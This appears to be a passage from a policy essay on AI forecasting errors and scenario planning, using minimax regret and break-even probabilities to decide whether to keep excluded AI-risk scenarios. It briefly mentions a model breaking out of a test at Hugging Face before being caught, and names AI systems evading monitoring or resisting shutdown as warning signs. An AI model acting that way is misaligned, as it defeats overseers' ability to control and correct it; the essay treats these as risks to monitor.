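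AI then passed much newer limits in mathematics. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said most experts agreed that AI couldn't solve maths problems that "require novel insight". In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the software that checked the proof, certified it the next day.

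These results also bear on GO-Science's slowest scenarios, published in June 2026, in which AI in 2030 is still limited at producing novel insights. In mathematics, that limit lasted about four months after publication. It may hold for longer in other fields, because a computer can check a proof and so give an AI system reliable feedback in training, but there is no equivalent check for a business strategy or a diplomatic plan. GO-Science likewise expects AI to do best where software can verify the answers.

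The Remote Labor Index is a broader test. It gives AI agents real freelance projects in areas such as design, architecture and data analysis, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its Claude Fable 5.2 model. This increase contradicts the OECD's stalled scenario, in which AI stays at about its October 2025 level until 2030, although progress could still stall at the current level.

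The older British set had a similar problem. GO-Science consulted more than 50 experts for its 2023 paper on the risks of advanced AI. In one of the paper's scenarios, AI Disappoints, the best systems of 2030 were only slightly ahead of those of 2023. GO-Science later cited measurements of the longest software tasks that AI could complete about half the time. The length of these tasks, measured in human working time, grew from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase. A department that planned for AI Disappoints would have had an outdated plan by 2026.

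People have overestimated AI as well. In April 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any single person by about the end of 2025. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, predicted that AI agents would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by the middle of that year, but the best scores that summer were about 75 per cent. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked specialists how much AI tools would speed up experienced programmers working on their own projects. Economists predicted that tasks would take 39 per cent less time, and machine-learning researchers 38 per cent less. In METR's trial, tasks took the programmers 19 per cent longer with the tools of early 2025.

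These cases show that experts can be wrong about the edges of the plausible range within a year or two, and minimax regret depends on those edges. The cases aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often forecasters err in each direction. If the government wrongly keeps C and chooses Heavy, its regret is at most 12, whereas if it wrongly deletes C and chooses Moderate, its regret could be 20. That difference is a reason to include more scenarios, though not an unlimited number.

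The record is much better evidence about the speed of AI progress than about its dangers. Rapid progress makes A less plausible, but it doesn't show whether B or C is coming. The government can infer from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that AI has become very capable, but not whether people will be able to control it. The break-in at Hugging Face is more relevant to C, but a model that gets out of a test and is then caught is still far from a catastrophe. Being right about capabilities therefore gives an adviser little authority on the question that divides Moderate from Heavy.

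### What an analyst can publish

Analysts have to set a plausibility cutoff, but they can show readers where it is and what depends on it. The simplest step is to publish the excluded scenarios with a reason for each, so that readers can judge each reason separately.

Some organisations already publish part of this. The Centre for Future Generations has described how it built its AI scenarios and which earlier projects it drew on, including work by RAND, Shell and the climate scientists who developed the socioeconomic pathways. GO-Science explains in an annex how each of its scenarios differs from the 2023 version. A similar annex could cover the eight combinations that its experts voted out.

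Publishing the reasons for excluding a scenario takes little extra work, because the team has usually discussed them already, but it has risks. A detailed account of a rejected biological attack scenario might help someone carry it out, so analysts would have to describe some scenarios only in outline or show them to a few trusted reviewers. A company that names a danger and dismisses it may face awkward questions in court if it later occurs. Opponents can also present an excluded scenario as a failed prediction, as President Trump did with the highest climate scenario.

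Reporting the choice with and without each excluded scenario is more useful. Suppose the government keeps only scenarios A and B, and excludes C and the scenario in which a later government abuses emergency powers.

| Scenarios added to A and B | Choice under minimax regret | Largest regret of that choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | Moderate | 3 |
| C | Heavy | 12 |
| Abuse of emergency powers | Light | 4 |
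| Both | Moderate | 20 |

Adding either excluded scenario alone changes the government's choice, but adding both leaves it unchanged. A report that tested them only one at a time would miss this. Testing every combination of two excluded scenarios means testing four lists, and GO-Science's eight would require 256. A computer can do that easily, but somebody must first estimate every option's losses in every excluded scenario. This takes a lot of work when the team left a scenario out because it couldn't model it. Rough estimates are often sufficient, since the analyst only needs to know whether a loss is large enough to change the choice.

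The analyst can then state the break-even probability for each scenario, which is about 30 per cent for C. For the abuse of emergency powers, it is 2.4 per cent if C is off the list and A and B are equally likely. Above that figure, Light has a lower expected loss than Moderate. An official who thought both scenarios had a 5 per cent chance might have excluded both for the same reason, but only the exclusion of C was safe, because 5 per cent is above the break-even probability for the abuse of emergency powers.

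A break-even figure can look more precise than it is. The 2.4 per cent depends on invented losses and on an assumption about A and B, so a real report should give a range. If the figure is too small for anyone to judge, the report should state that the calculation hasn't settled the choice.

The last step is to say in advance what evidence would bring an excluded scenario back. For C, the evidence might be an AI system that evades monitoring outside a test, or one that resists being shut down. The government would have to set these conditions before anyone knew which policy the conditions would favour, or officials could keep changing them. The thresholds in company frameworks work similarly, since a model that reaches one triggers stronger safeguards.

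Watching for such evidence costs money. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in 2026 is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and Constantin reports that it adds about 20 per cent to the computing required. The warning may also come too late, because nobody knows what the early signs would look like.
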